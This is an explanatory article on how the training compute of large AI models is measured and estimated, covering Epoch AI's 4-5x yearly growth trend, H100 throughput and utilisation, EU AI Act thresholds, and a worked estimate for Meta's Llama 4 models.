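# The largest AI training runs of 2024–2026 and the 4–5x yearly growth trend in training compute

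## What is counted as the compute of a training run

Large AI models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and xAI's Grok are neural networks, which produce their output through long chains of simple arithmetic using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a cluster of chips feeds text through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. The total amount of arithmetic is the model's training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of several thousand models, puts the growth in training compute since 2010 at 4.4x a year in *Data on AI Models*.

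Most of the companies that carried out the largest training runs of 2024 to 2026 no longer publish how much compute they used, so it is hard to establish whether those runs kept up the 4–5x yearly growth. Outsiders estimate the compute instead, and their estimates differ partly because they count different things.

### Operations, speeds and chip-hours

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in a single step, which by convention counts as two FLOP. A training run's compute is a total in FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP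 per second (FLOP/s). Writers often confuse the two, partly because "FLOPS" can stand for either.

People write these totals in powers of ten, so 1e25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 1e26 is ten times as much. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one operation a second without stopping, 1e25 operations would take about 40 million years. GPT-4, from March 2023, was the first model that Epoch AI places at the 1e25 scale. A run of that size cost tens of millions of dollars on 2025 hardware. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its data above 1e26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025.

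Chip time gives a more practical sense of size. The usual unit is the H100-hour, one hour of work by one Nvidia H100 chip. Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, derives the chip's top speed from its design, using BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Each of the chip's 528 tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, does 512 multiply-adds per clock tick. A multiply-add counts as two FLOP, so the chip does 540,672 FLOP per tick, or about 989 trillion FLOP/s at 1.83 billion ticks a second. In an hour, that is 3.56e18 FLOP.

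No training run reaches its chips' peak speed, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and for results from other chips. The share of peak speed that goes into useful work is called utilisation. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. At 40% utilisation, an H100-hour provides 1.42e18 FLOP, so a run of 1e26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips.

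| Number format | Peak speed of one H100 (trillion FLOP/s) | FLOP per H100-hour at peak | FLOP per H100-hour at 40% | H100-hours for 1e26 FLOP at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16-bit) | 989 | 3.56e18 | 1.42e18 | 70 million |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 1,979 | 7.12e18 | 2.85e18 | 35 million |

The second row matters because the number format can double an estimate of a run's compute. FP8 stores each number in 8 bits, which is less exact than 16, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists twice as many operations per second for the H100 in FP8 as in BF16. Epoch counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. If an estimate multiplies chips by time, the same 70 million H100-hours therefore give 1e26 FLOP in BF16 and 2e26 in FP8. An estimate based on the size of the model and the amount of data is the same for both formats, because the FP8 run does the same number of operations and finishes sooner.

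Outsiders often do not know which numeric format a developer used. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) could identify it for only 272 of 837 notable models. In May 2025, BF16 was the common choice and FP8 was just emerging. But the first models to use a new format tend to be near the frontier, and developers of many recent high-profile models have released too little technical detail to show which format they used.

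Nvidia's H100 datasheet can lead to another twofold error. It lists the chip's BF16 speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, with an asterisk indicating that the figure assumes sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a fixed pattern. The chip does no extra arithmetic, and Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a page for users of a university cluster, tells them to halve the starred figures. The error is easy to miss when the number is copied without its asterisk, because 1,979 is also the chip's true FP8 speed.

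Utilisation is a smaller source of error. If the real value lies between 30% and 50%, it is at most a quarter above or below an assumed 40%. Still, almost everyone who estimates from hardware has to assume it. Of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's database, only 63 have a value for the share of peak speed that goes into arithmetic that contributes to the finished model. Only 25 have a value for the looser measure, which counts all the work the hardware performed, including work that never affected the model.

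### Where a run begins and ends

Developers train a modern language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text and other data. The resulting base model can continue a passage fluently but does not yet behave as an assistant. Post-training, which turns it into one, includes practice on examples of good answers and, increasingly, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Strictly speaking, training compute is the total FLOP of both phases of the final run.

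Epoch's documentation is not quite consistent about whether training compute includes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). One part defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, while another puts fine-tuning in its own column, which has an entry for only 260 of the 3,731 models. The difference hardly mattered when post-training added little compute. But if a developer used a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, an estimate that covers only pretraining will be too low by an amount that outsiders usually cannot check.

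Because the count covers only the final training run, it also leaves out the smaller models that researchers train beforehand to choose the architecture, data mix and settings, as well as large runs that fail or end early. Other models in the same family are counted separately. Meta reported that pretraining the Llama 2 family took 3.3 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips, but only the 1.72 million hours used for the largest model, Llama 2 70B, count toward that model's total.

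Developers and outside users can fine-tune one base model into dozens of products for chat, coding or reasoning. Epoch counts the base model and its variants as one training run. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by post-training its earlier V3, and Epoch counts the two as a single model. Epoch groups variants this way partly because nobody could track them all, though it concedes that some are significant in their own right. The rule also keeps V3's pretraining, on about 14.8 trillion tokens, from appearing in the data twice, once for V3 and again for R1.

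European regulators count compute differently. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one, the European Commission adds the large model's compute to the small one's, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. Epoch leaves out the large model's compute for OpenAI's o1-mini and its successors, which it puts below 1e25 FLOP because of their small size. The European total also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory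 guidelines*, while Epoch's definition does not mention it. These different rules can give a single model two defensible totals, several times apart.

### What developers disclose

Meta published Llama 2's chip-hours, number of parameters (70 billion) and training data size (2 trillion tokens), so Epoch could estimate the training compute in two independent ways. The first multiplies 1.72 million chip-hours by the A100's BF16 speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 40%, which gives 7.7e23 FLOP. The second counts the operations needed to train on each token, which are about two FLOP per parameter to make a prediction and four more to calculate the corrections to the parameters. Multiplying six by 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens gives 8.4e23 FLOP. The two estimates differ by 9%, and a utilisation of 43–44% instead of 40% would make them match.

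No such check is possible for GPT-4. OpenAI released the model in March 2023 without publishing its training compute, and Epoch's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP rests on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run. Developers now commonly leave this figure unpublished. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, April 2024) counted 81 models above 1e23 FLOP and another 86 that might be above it but whose training details could not be confirmed. It ended with an appeal to developers to report their training compute. Epoch's database has since grown to 3,731 models, 1,429 of which have a compute figure. Epoch AI's *AI Models* gives "months" of training and "trillions" of data points as examples of company statements that are compatible with a wide range of values.

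Regulators also use training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that a developer can estimate it before training starts and that an outside party, such as a cloud company, can verify it without seeing proprietary details, but calls it an imperfect proxy for risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP. The provider may contest the presumption. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) give two ways to estimate the total, one based on hardware and one on architecture, both of which Epoch used for Llama 2.

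Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the threshold or when they expect it to, and must include the estimated compute and the method used to estimate it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* adds that the notification can be due before training has finished. The summary of training content that providers publish under the Act is a separate document and has no field for compute or parameters.

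OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the company put its current flagship model on the European market, gives a good idea of how much the public is told about a training run. For text, OpenAI ticked the highest of the form's three boxes, "More than 10 trillion tokens", which has no upper limit. It covers only the size of the data, which a developer may train on more than once. Assuming exactly 10 trillion tokens and a single pass, the compute is 6e24 FLOP if 100 billion parameters work on each token and 6e25 FLOP if a trillion do. With 100 trillion tokens, both figures are ten times higher. All of these combinations are consistent with the form.

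In the summary, OpenAI states that Astra "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", which would make it a new training run in Epoch's sense and not a variant of GPT-5. The summary also lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that produced synthetic data for the training, so the European total for Astra should include some computation that an estimate of the run alone would leave out.

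### How sure the estimates are

In its list of 33 models above 1e25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, Epoch AI labels each compute estimate as high-precision, low-precision or speculative. It doesn't define these labels numerically there, but it explains its choice for almost every model, which makes the meaning of the labels fairly clear.

Nine models are high-precision, none of them from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. For most of the nine, the developer published the parameter count and the size of the data, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B (3.8e25 FLOP). For Grok 3, Epoch used the training time, the available hardware and public statements by xAI and Elon Musk. Fourteen models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Claude, are low-precision. Their estimates rest on indirect evidence: a remark about cost, partial information on hardware, or benchmark imputation, which estimates a model's compute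 by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. The remaining ten are speculative. Epoch gives no figure for eight of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but judges that a model this good from a company with this many chips probably took more than 1e25 FLOP.

The division between high-precision and low-precision estimates is not entirely consistent. The estimate for Aramco's Metabrain is classed as low-precision, although it is based on a parameter count and a data size, like the high-precision estimate for Llama 3.1 405B. The estimate for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is classed as high-precision, although Epoch calls it preliminary because the model was still in training at the time.

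Epoch uses a second set of grades across its whole database and, unlike the first set, defines them numerically. "Confident" means there is a 90% probability that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate in either direction. For "Likely" the factor is 10, and for "Speculative" it is about 31. Each grade describes the least certain of compute, parameters and data size, so a poor grade does not always mean the compute estimate is poor. Epoch does not match the two sets of labels one to one, and GPT-4 is a reason for caution in doing so. It is low-precision in the list of 33 and is the documentation's own example of a Speculative estimate. Taken literally, the Speculative grade would allow its compute to be anywhere from 6.8e23 FLOP, less than Llama 2 70B, to 6.5e26 FLOP, more than Grok 3.

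If the largest runs grow about 4.5x a year, a margin of 3x equals nine months of growth, 10x equals a year and a half, and 31x equals more than two years. A model whose Likely estimate falls exactly on the trend could therefore be a year and a half behind or ahead of it.

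## How the 4–5x yearly trend was measured

The 4–5x figure comes from an Epoch AI study of models released up to May 2024. Epoch had compute estimates for 333 "notable" models released since 2010, compared with 98 in its earlier analysis, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). A model counted as notable if its paper had more than 1,000 citations, it set a record on a recognised benchmark, it was historically important, or many people used a product built on it. Some notable models were missing from the list, and Epoch could not estimate the compute for others.

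### Fitting the line

Epoch's method assumes that compute multiplies by the same factor every year. If C₀ is the compute at the start and g is the yearly growth factor, the compute after t years is:

C(t) = C₀ × g^t

On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line with slope log₁₀ g. Epoch therefore fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's compute by release date, a method called log-linear regression. A slope of 0.6 corresponds to growth of 4x a year and a slope of 0.7 to 5x. To see how much the slope depended on which models were in the sample, Epoch drew new samples at random from the same list, with some models appearing more than once and others not at all, and fitted the line again each time. The spread of these slopes gives the intervals in the table below.

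If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, it doubles every 12 × log 2 / log g months, which is 6 months at 4x a year and 5.2 months at 5x. Over the three and a half years from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to September 2026, compute grows 128-fold at 4x a year and 280-fold at 5x, a 2.2-fold difference. That is less than the threefold margin on the estimates Epoch grades as Confident, so the compute of a single model isn't enough to tell which rate is right.

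Epoch ran the regression on several groups of models:

| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7–4.6x |
| Frontier models (top 10 by compute at release) | from 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9–5.7x |
| Frontier models, recent | from about 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6–4.9x |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4–12.2x |
| Top 10 language models, recent | from about mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1–7.3x |
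| OpenAI's top models | from August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5–10.2x |
| Google DeepMind's top models | from July 2012 | 4.9x | 3.8–6.1x |
| Meta AI's top models | from July 2015 | 7.1x | 4.8–10.1x |

These are 90% intervals, though Epoch labels the ranges for Meta and for recent language models as 80% in its summary and 90% in its main text.

The 9.5x figure for language models is the furthest from the headline 4–5x. Epoch starts that series in June 2017, when a paper introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Language models were then much smaller than the largest game-playing and image models, so they had room to grow faster until they caught up around mid-2020, close to the launch of GPT-3. The ten largest language models have since grown about 5x a year.

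Growth in training compute for frontier models as a whole slowed earlier, around 2018. Epoch tentatively suggests that researchers had been running experiments that were small for the chips available, so they could scale up quickly once they saw that larger models worked better. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

How much growth slowed depends on whether two models are included. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing systems from 2017, used most of their training compute to simulate games, and Epoch's 2024 estimates for them were far above those for other models of the time. Epoch left them out and found growth of 4.2x a year since 2018. Including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3x. Epoch seems to have revised the estimates since. Its later list, which runs to September 2025, gives 6.5e20 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 3.4e20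 for AlphaGo Master. Both are less than a tenth of the figure for GNMT, a Google translation model from 2016, so on those numbers neither would be an outlier.

Epoch AI also checked the rate by projecting forward from GPT-3's compute. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra both fell between the 4x and 5x lines. This test is weaker than it sounds because the data used to estimate those rates already included both models. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch would have found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. By GPT-4's release, those two projections would have differed by a factor of almost nine. GPT-4 would have fallen between them, but the method would have been much less useful to a forecaster in 2020 than the later fit suggests.

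### Updates since 2024

Epoch AI later fit a trend to 428 notable models. The headline figure on its page is 4.4x a year, but the regression table on the same page gives 4.7x, with a 90% interval of 4.3–5.2x.

Epoch AI now most often quotes the growth rate for frontier language models alone. Its September 2026 summary of its findings put that rate at roughly 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4–6x. Epoch AI's draft page *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds a similar rate of 4.8x a year (4.1–5.6x), based on 42 language models that were among the five largest at release. Release date explains 91% of the variation in the logarithm of these models' compute, compared with 60% for notable models in general, which include many small ones.

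Epoch AI did not revise the 5x figure during 2026. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November, still shows it, with a doubling time of 5.2 months. Its *AI scaling* page, which lists the organisation's work on the subject, has no new study of training compute from April to November 2026.

The unchanged number is weak evidence that the trend continued through 2026, because Epoch seems to have had few new data points. In September it still named Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run. The dashboard also shows that the trend among the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5x a year that takes 5.7 years, so a line starting in January 2020 would reach that level in autumn 2025.

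### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

A run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by the time they run and the speed at which they work. Epoch AI measured the growth of each factor separately for frontier models since 2018:

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50–1.91x | about 40% |
| Length of run | 1.53x | 1.37–1.71x | about 33% |
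| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36–1.48x | about 27% |

The shares come from the logarithms of the growth factors, because logarithms add when the factors multiply. Multiplying the three rates gives 3.6x a year, less than the 4.17x Epoch found by fitting training compute directly. The two figures differ because developers disclose the number of chips for some models and the length of the run for others, so each rate comes from a somewhat different set of models. For models with all three values, the product grew 4.27x a year, and Epoch found no statistically significant difference between that and the direct figure.

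Utilisation could be a fourth factor. Epoch left it out because estimates were available for only 22 models and suggested growth of only about 1.1x a year.

Some of the growth in chip speed probably comes from shorter number formats. In a separate analysis of power use, Epoch AI credits them with an eightfold improvement over about ten years. A developer that switches from BF16 to FP8 can double the compute of a run without buying more chips. In the same analysis, Epoch AI estimates that run length increased only fourfold, or about 1.15x a year if that increase covers the same ten years, well below the 1.53x in the table.

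Most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4x a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0–3.1x). Compute grew about 4.2x a year, so spending accounts for roughly 60% of the growth and cheaper computation for the rest. Epoch's November 2026 dashboard shows costs rising faster, at 3.5x a year.

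### The limit on run length

Of the three sources of growth, longer runs are the most likely to reach a limit soon. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown 1.4x a year since 2020, based on 38 models. At that rate, a three-month run becomes a 16-month run in five years. At some point a developer does better by waiting for improved chips and methods and then training for a shorter time.

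Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out where that point lies. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline T. It buys chips at time S and trains until the deadline. If the compute that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year, the total compute is proportional to:

e^(gS) × (T − S)

A later start makes the first term larger and the second smaller. Setting the derivative to zero gives g(T − S) = 1, so the best run lasts 1/g years. Their estimate of g = 0.281 for chips gives 3.6 years.

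Training methods also improve, which reduces the compute needed for the same result. A developer largely commits to a method when the run starts, so the rate of improvement adds to g. Epoch's updated calculation uses yearly improvements of 3x in algorithms and 1.35x in computing power per dollar. As continuous rates, these are 1.10 and 0.30, which sum to 1.40, and 1/1.40 of a year is 8.6 months. The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

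A longer run can lose to a shorter one that starts later. For example, one company starts a three-year run today, while a rival waits two years and then spends the same amount on a one-year run. By then, the rival's chips do 1.8 times as much computation per dollar, and its methods need only a ninth of the compute for the same result. Although it trains for a third of the time, its run has 5.5 times as much effective compute.

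The result is sensitive to the assumed speed of algorithmic progress. Epoch's range is 2x to 6x a year, and the same formula gives a best length of about 12 months at 2x and under 6 months at 6x. If budgets are also rising and the developer can't add chips during a run, it has more reason to wait, and Sevilla and colleagues get 6.5 months. If the developer can add chips but must keep its original training method, they get 10.2 months, a case they added in May 2026. Both figures use their older, slower estimate of algorithmic progress. The model also assumes that developers buy their chips. A company that rents a small part of a cloud provider's capacity can wait until close to the deadline and then use many more chips for a short time.

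Epoch's central estimate is that run lengths will reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029, so the limit may already have affected some runs in 2026. The earlier draft assumed a one-year limit and put the date in 2029.

Once runs stop getting longer, compute can grow only through more and faster chips. Multiplying those two rates from the decomposition gives 2.4x a year. The draft instead estimates 3.2x (2.3–4.3x) by taking the models with a known training time, calculating how much compute their clusters could have supplied in one year, and fitting a line to the results. At 3x a year, compute grows 47-fold in three and a half years, about a sixth as much as at 5x.

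Developers could make up the difference by enlarging their clusters faster or by spreading a run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. But they would be competing for a limited supply of chips. According to Epoch's dashboard, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. If the largest run kept growing 5x a year without getting longer, it would need twice the share of new chips each year.

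### How much the slope depends on the method

The estimated growth rate depends little on how many models count as frontier. Epoch AI repeated the fit for every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20, and yearly growth since 2010 stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x. It did not show the result for a cut-off of one, which would include only models that set a compute record when released. An Epoch AI page from April 2025 used the top 5, while the 2024 study and later pages use the top 10, but this difference probably has little effect on the estimate.

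The growth estimate depends on how frontier models are defined. Epoch's 2022 paper defined them by how far their compute exceeded the average over a two-year window. Applied to the 2024 data, that rule gives growth of 3.7x a year, compared with 5.3x under the top-10 rule. The criteria for notable models have also changed. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model now needs more than 5,000 citations to qualify by citation count, and a high training cost is enough to make a model notable. The cost rule selects models partly for their compute, which is the quantity the regression is meant to measure.

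Changing the starting year affects the measured growth rate more when the change crosses a slowdown. Frontier training compute grew 5.3x a year measured from 2010 and 4.2x a year measured from 2018. Smaller shifts have less effect. Breaking growth down into number of chips, training time and chip speed gives similar results from 2017, 2018 or 2019, except that chip speed grows 1.6x a year from 2017 and 1.4x from 2018. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* found a much larger change in the trend around 2010. Compute doubled every 17 to 29 months before deep learning and every 4 to 9 months afterwards.

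Short periods give very unreliable growth estimates. For the 27 months from February 2022 to May 2024, Epoch estimated growth of 4.4x a year, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. Its fit to OpenAI's five flagship GPT models gave 10.9x a year, with an interval of 4x to 63x. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compared the median compute of notable models from year to year and found growth of 48x in 2024 and 1.35x in 2025, an average of about 8x a year. A median can jump like this when the mix of models in the sample changes, even if the largest runs grow steadily.

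Many of the recent data points are estimates, and the regression assumes that their errors are unbiased. But when a developer does not publish its chip time, Epoch AI may estimate it by comparison with typical runs, and it takes unknown utilisation from comparable models of the same period. These estimates will tend to land near whatever was normal at the time, so they are poor evidence that the trend continued.

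Benchmark imputation has a related weakness. If a developer got a higher score through better data or methods, the estimate of its compute will be too high. Epoch tries to limit the error by basing its estimates on models of similar efficiency. For the leading language models of 2024, that meant models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3. Epoch also tells users to leave imputed values out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, but it does not mention leaving them out when describing its own trend regression.

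Random errors in the compute estimates largely cancel out, but errors in the same direction can bias the measured growth rate. If true growth since 2020 were 4x a year, with models spread evenly over six years, and every estimate from the last two years were three times too high, the regression would show 5.1x. The same error in a regression starting in 2010 would raise 4x only to about 4.2x, so the newer figure for language models is more sensitive to such errors.

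The regression excludes models without a compute estimate. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast of how many models will pass various compute thresholds, warns that selection effects in the database limit its own projections. The list of 428 models contains no GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 4. Only Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, all released between February and July 2025, are above 1e26 FLOP. The top end of the trend line therefore depends on how well outsiders estimated the compute of two models from xAI and one from OpenAI.

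## Counting operations from published details: Llama 4

If a developer publishes how large a model is and how much data it trained on, outsiders can calculate the training compute with one multiplication, as Epoch did for Llama 2:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones used to process a given token. Many language models use all of their parameters for every token, but some use only a small part at a time. The formula doesn't require guessing how long or how efficiently the chips ran, which makes it the most reliable method outsiders have. The European Commission also offers a version of it to developers, and accepts any method that developers judge accurate to within 30%.

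Few companies publish both numbers. In April 2025, Meta published them for Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, along with the chip time used to train each model. For the much larger Llama 4 Behemoth, it published only some of the details.

### Where the 6 comes from

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying a list of numbers by a large table of parameters. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and so a million parameters. To get one output, the chip multiplies each input by a separate parameter and adds up the results, which takes about 2,000 FLOP. All 1,000 outputs take about 2 million FLOP, or two per parameter. Running a token through every layer is called the forward pass. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the same ratio for many common layer types.

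Training then compares the prediction with the real next token and works backwards from the error. In each layer, the backward pass calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which is used to correct the layer below. It also calculates how the error depends on each parameter, which determines how far to shift that parameter. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes four FLOP per parameter, as *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) also explains. Adding the two from the forward pass gives six FLOP per parameter for every token.

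Real networks depart slightly from the 2:1 ratio. According to Epoch AI, the backward pass through the first layer takes only as much computation as the forward pass, presumably because no layer below it needs an error signal. In a model with 100 equal layers, that lowers the total by about 0.3%. The ratio can also rise to 3:1 when a model trains on small batches, because the chips have to update every parameter once per batch. Large language models use batches far too big for this to matter. DeepSeek V3's reached 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. When Epoch AI measured the ratio with software that counts operations, the software made errors on the backward pass. After correcting them, Epoch judged a ratio of 2:1 very likely, at least for its own test setup.

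The formula leaves out the part of attention in which a model compares each token with the others in the sequence. These comparisons use no parameters, and the number of operations they take per token grows in proportion to the sequence's length. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* treats them as a small correction when the sequence is shorter than 12 times the model's width, the number of values it keeps for each token. The European Commission's version of this condition uses the total number of parameters instead of the width. Almost any model would meet it, since a model with a billion parameters would fail only on sequences of billions of tokens.

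Omitting attention usually changes the count only slightly, as with Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. All 405 billion of its parameters are active, so Epoch's estimate of 3.8e25 FLOP implies training on 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta trained it mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on sequences of 131,000. *Training Compute Thresholds* compared the simple formula with a detailed count that includes attention. The detailed count came to 4.06e25 FLOP, a difference of about 6%. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, which at 40% utilisation would need 68 days to do 3.8e25 FLOP. That is within the two to four months the same study gives as the usual length of a large run.

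### Active and total parameters

Llama 4 was Meta's first family of mixture-of-experts models. In such a model, some layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), these layers in Maverick have 128 experts plus a shared one, and each token goes to the shared expert and one of the 128. The other 127 do no arithmetic for that token in the forward pass and, because they don't affect the prediction, need none in the backward pass.

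Only the active parameters count toward training compute. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick 400 billion, but both have 17 billion active ones, so training either model on one token takes about 102 billion FLOP. For Behemoth, Meta gave 288 billion active parameters out of nearly 2 trillion, so counting all of them would overstate its compute by a factor of about seven. The European Commission's guidelines use the total parameter count in their compute formula, but they offer the formula only for dense models, in which every parameter is active.

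### Behemoth's missing token count

Epoch estimates that training Behemoth took 5.2e25 FLOP. Dividing that by six times 288 billion gives 30 trillion tokens, but Meta never gave a token count for Behemoth by name. It wrote that "the overall data mixture for training consisted of more than 30 trillion tokens" directly after a sentence about Behemoth's chips, but that mixture could equally be the one used for all the Llama 4 models. Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, the model card for Scout and Maverick, lists about 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. If Behemoth trained on as many tokens as Maverick, its compute was 3.8e25 FLOP, the same as Llama 3.1 405B. If it trained on as many as Scout, its compute was 6.9e25 FLOP.

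The true figure could be higher still if Meta trained on the same data more than once. The formula counts a token every time the model trains on it, so two passes through 30 trillion tokens would take 1.04e26 FLOP. It is hard to say whether a second pass would have been worthwhile. In *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter pointed out that the experiments on repeated data by Muennighoff and colleagues used at most 900 billion tokens, including repeats, and models of up to 9 billion parameters. Behemoth had more than 30 times as many training tokens and parameters.

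Meta also disclosed that it pretrained Behemoth in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs, each doing 390 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, the estimated 5.2e25 FLOP would take about 48 days. That is plausible, but Meta did not publish how long the run took, so the estimate is unconfirmed.

These figures cover only pretraining. Meta described "large-scale reinforcement learning" for Behemoth but did not say how much it did. Counting it would also require an extra term in the formula, because the model must generate its attempts before training on them, which takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token.

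### What the chip-hours show

Meta published the parameters, tokens and H100-hours for Scout and Maverick, so both methods can be used. For Behemoth, the table uses the 30 trillion tokens implied by Epoch's estimate and assumes the GPUs were H100s.

| | Scout | Maverick | Behemoth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 17 billion | 288 billion |
| Total parameters | 109 billion | 400 billion | nearly 2 trillion |
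| Training tokens | 40 trillion | 22 trillion | 30 trillion (inferred) |
| Compute from the formula | 4.1e24 FLOP | 2.2e24 FLOP | 5.2e25 FLOP |
| H100-hours | 5.0 million | 2.38 million | 37 million (inferred) |
| Speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 227 | 262 | 390 (stated by Meta) |
| Share of BF16 peak | 23% | 26% | 39% |
| Share of FP8 peak | 11% | 13% | 20% |

Scout and Maverick both had utilization below the 30–50% that Epoch considers typical of large runs, even measured against the lower BF16 peak. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives a wider range of 20–60%, which would include them. Meta wrote that it used FP8 for efficient training, and even Behemoth reached only 20% of the FP8 peak.

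Estimating Scout's training compute from chip-hours alone would have produced a large overestimate. Assuming BF16 and 40% utilisation gives 7.1e24 FLOP, 1.7 times the formula's figure. Assuming FP8 at the same utilisation gives 1.4e25, which is 3.5 times the formula's figure and above the EU's threshold of 1e25. For Maverick, the same two assumptions give 1.5 and 3 times the formula's figure. Behemoth's speed, by contrast, is almost exactly 40% of the BF16 peak. If these runs are representative, a doubling of peak speed in FP8 does not mean that a run gets twice as much useful computation from each chip.

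Several things could explain the low figures for Scout and Maverick. Chips in a mixture-of-experts run have to pass tokens between experts, which takes time. Developers also often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them, which keeps the chips busy without adding to the formula's count. Hardware failures are a less likely cause, since they occurred about every three hours in Llama 3's training but reduced utilisation by only an estimated 1%, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*.

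The formula's estimate may also be too low. Meta pretrained Scout with sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, and attention takes more computation per token as sequences get longer. If Scout's chips ran as fast as Behemoth's, its training would have taken 7.0e24 FLOP, 72% more than the formula gives. Meta did not publish how much of the training used long sequences, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap those sequences explain.

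Even so, the formula puts Scout and Maverick well below the EU threshold. Maverick learned partly from Behemoth's outputs, but Behemoth's 5.2e25 FLOP would not push it over the threshold, because the European Commission's guidelines list "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" among the things a developer need not count. Technology's Legal Edge summarised the guidelines differently, as adding a teacher model's compute to the student's.

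### What became of Behemoth

In its announcement of 5 April 2025, Meta previewed Behemoth, which was still training, as its most powerful model yet. It claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the public material, advises treating the announcement's comparisons as marketing and keeping them separate from the test results in the model card, which covers only Scout and Maverick.

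Meta has not put Behemoth on general release. In August 2026, its *Llama 4 models* page offered only Scout and Maverick for download. Lockwood writes in his notes on *Llama 4* that Meta aborted the model before release because it performed poorly. That is one person's account on a personal site, but it is consistent with Meta's long silence about the model.

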